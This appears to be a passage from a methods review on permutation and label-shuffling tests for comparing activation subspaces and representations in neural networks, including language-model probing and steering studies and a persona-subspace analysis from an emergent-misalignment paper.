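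Random contrasts rank the roles so well because social scale is closely tied to the largest source of variation among them, so their success does not show that the model ignores social scale. A fairer test of the ordering would shuffle the levels while keeping the first principal component fixed, which is not circular because that component is computed without labels. The alignment between the axis and the first component remains significant under all three schemes that rebuild the axis. Qin and colleagues also find that the average position along the axis rises from each level to the next, but the gap between the top two levels is not significant under any scheme.

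### Relabelling finished subspaces

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares persona subspaces from four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) with writing-style subspaces from the same domains. Both kinds overlap far more than the isotropic null predicts, but the style subspaces overlap more (0.801 versus 0.513).

The study obtained the persona subspaces by running Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the author as reckless and once after a prompt describing the author as cautious. It then subtracted one set of activations from the other and kept the top four directions of the differences.

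Ordinary label shuffling does not work for this kind of estimator. Swapping the labels "reckless" and "cautious" within a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's difference. Without centring, the top directions of the differences do not depend on these signs, so every shuffle returns the original subspace and p is always 1.

The study instead relabelled the finished subspaces. It pooled the four persona subspaces with the four style subspaces, randomly labelled four of them "persona", and recomputed the difference in average overlap. There was no evidence that persona subspaces overlap more with each other than style subspaces do (p = 0.9885). The same comparison with topic subspaces, which have an average overlap of 0.455, gave p = 0.0017. However, there are only 70 ways to divide eight subspaces into two labelled groups of four, so an exact p-value cannot be below 1/70, or about 0.014.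 The topic result is best read as the strongest one this test can give.

The comparison with style also has a problem that permuting labels cannot fix. Formal and casual language differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, so style subspaces from different domains resemble each other. The paper therefore tests whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. It combines the four domains into one rank-8 subspace each for persona, style and topic, and reports an overlap of 0.182 between persona and style and 0.097 between persona and topic.

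Both values are far above the isotropic level of 0.0016 but lower than almost all the values from relabelled subspaces (p = 0.0149 for style and 0.0089 for topic, again at the limit of the test). Persona and style therefore share some structure, but most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

Relabelling finished subspaces takes little compute, but it does not repeat the estimation. A more thorough test would pool the persona and style differences within each domain, shuffle which type each prompt pair belongs to, and extract the subspaces again. With 12 pairs of each type, each domain has about 2.7 million possible assignments, so p-values could fall below the current limit of 1/70.

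### Shuffling the pairing between samples

When researchers compare two networks by their responses to the same samples, they can shuffle how the samples are paired across the networks, which is equivalent to shuffling labels. This is an empirical version of the Jacobi null for two datasets, and it also works for scores whose null distribution has no known formula.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used it to re-examine a claim by Huh and colleagues that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. More capable networks also tend to be wider, and width alone raises many similarity scores. For two sets of independent features with equal variances of 1, the squared covariances between the sets add up on average to

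d₁·d₂ / (n − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the widths and n is the number of samples. This is the k1·k2/d rule with n − 1 as the ambient dimension.

Their calibrated score is

max[(s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0],

where s is the measured similarity, s_max is its highest possible value and τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, with the real score included among them. It resembles the chance-corrected overlap, but subtracts the 95th percentile instead of the mean. Any score within the usual range of chance therefore becomes exactly zero.

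Deeper networks have another advantage, because studies often report the most similar pair of layers and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network and recompute the maximum for each shuffle. This usually gives a lower null than shuffling each layer independently, which would make neighbouring layers behave like separate attempts and so raise the maximum. Their simulations also show that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation in place.

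The researchers compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA (a form of centred kernel alignment) and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The trend also largely disappeared for a score based on canonical correlations. However, the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that measures how often two networks agree on a sample's ten nearest neighbours. The chance level of that score is 10/1,023, whatever the width of the networks. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which samples are close to each other, but not on their overall geometry.

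*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that the agreement is only local. It uses the same calibration, choosing the best pair of layers again within each permutation, but adds a score for large-scale structure. The score is the number of links two networks share when all the samples in each network are connected by the shortest possible set of links. After calibration, this score also rises with capability.

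The trend weakened for both nearest neighbours and large-scale structure when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match. They argue that networks converge on which samples are related, and much less on the exact distances between them. Both studies use the same null, so their disagreement is about what the scores measure. Gröger and colleagues caution that their guarantees require exchangeable samples, so clustered data need restricted shuffles.

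### Use in language-model research

Shuffled labels are a common check on probes. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label and test how well a probe can learn it. If a probe does well on random labels, its success on real ones may reflect its capacity to memorise. More recent studies often shuffle the real labels instead. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports an accuracy of 48.75% for a two-way probe with shuffled labels, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) refits its probe on shuffled labels with the same settings as the main experiment, then tests it on unshuffled data.

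Some studies also use shuffled labels as a control for interventions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) refits its directions on shuffled labels and also uses a covariance-matched null. The covariance-matched null tests whether any typical direction in activation space would have the same effect, while the shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone could produce it. The paper also confirms that the shuffled data determine the fitted effects at least as well as the real data do, so the null is not artificially weak. Ferraz and colleagues steered their models along three directions fitted to shuffled games. In both Qwen models, the real direction had a larger effect than any of the three, although three shuffles are too few for a p-value.

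Permuting labels to test the overlap itself seems much less common. The clearest language-model examples, from Ferraz and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues, compare single directions. Studies of higher-rank subspaces, such as those by Feucht and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, tend to use random subspaces of the same rank instead.

The computation required may be part of the reason. Feucht and colleagues find each subspace by training it to change the model's answers, so 1,000 shuffles would mean training 1,000 more subspaces for every variable. Kumar and colleagues use class means, so each shuffle would require only new averages of stored activations. Shuffling labels would also give them a stricter test than comparison with uniform random subspaces, which most of their concept pairs passed.
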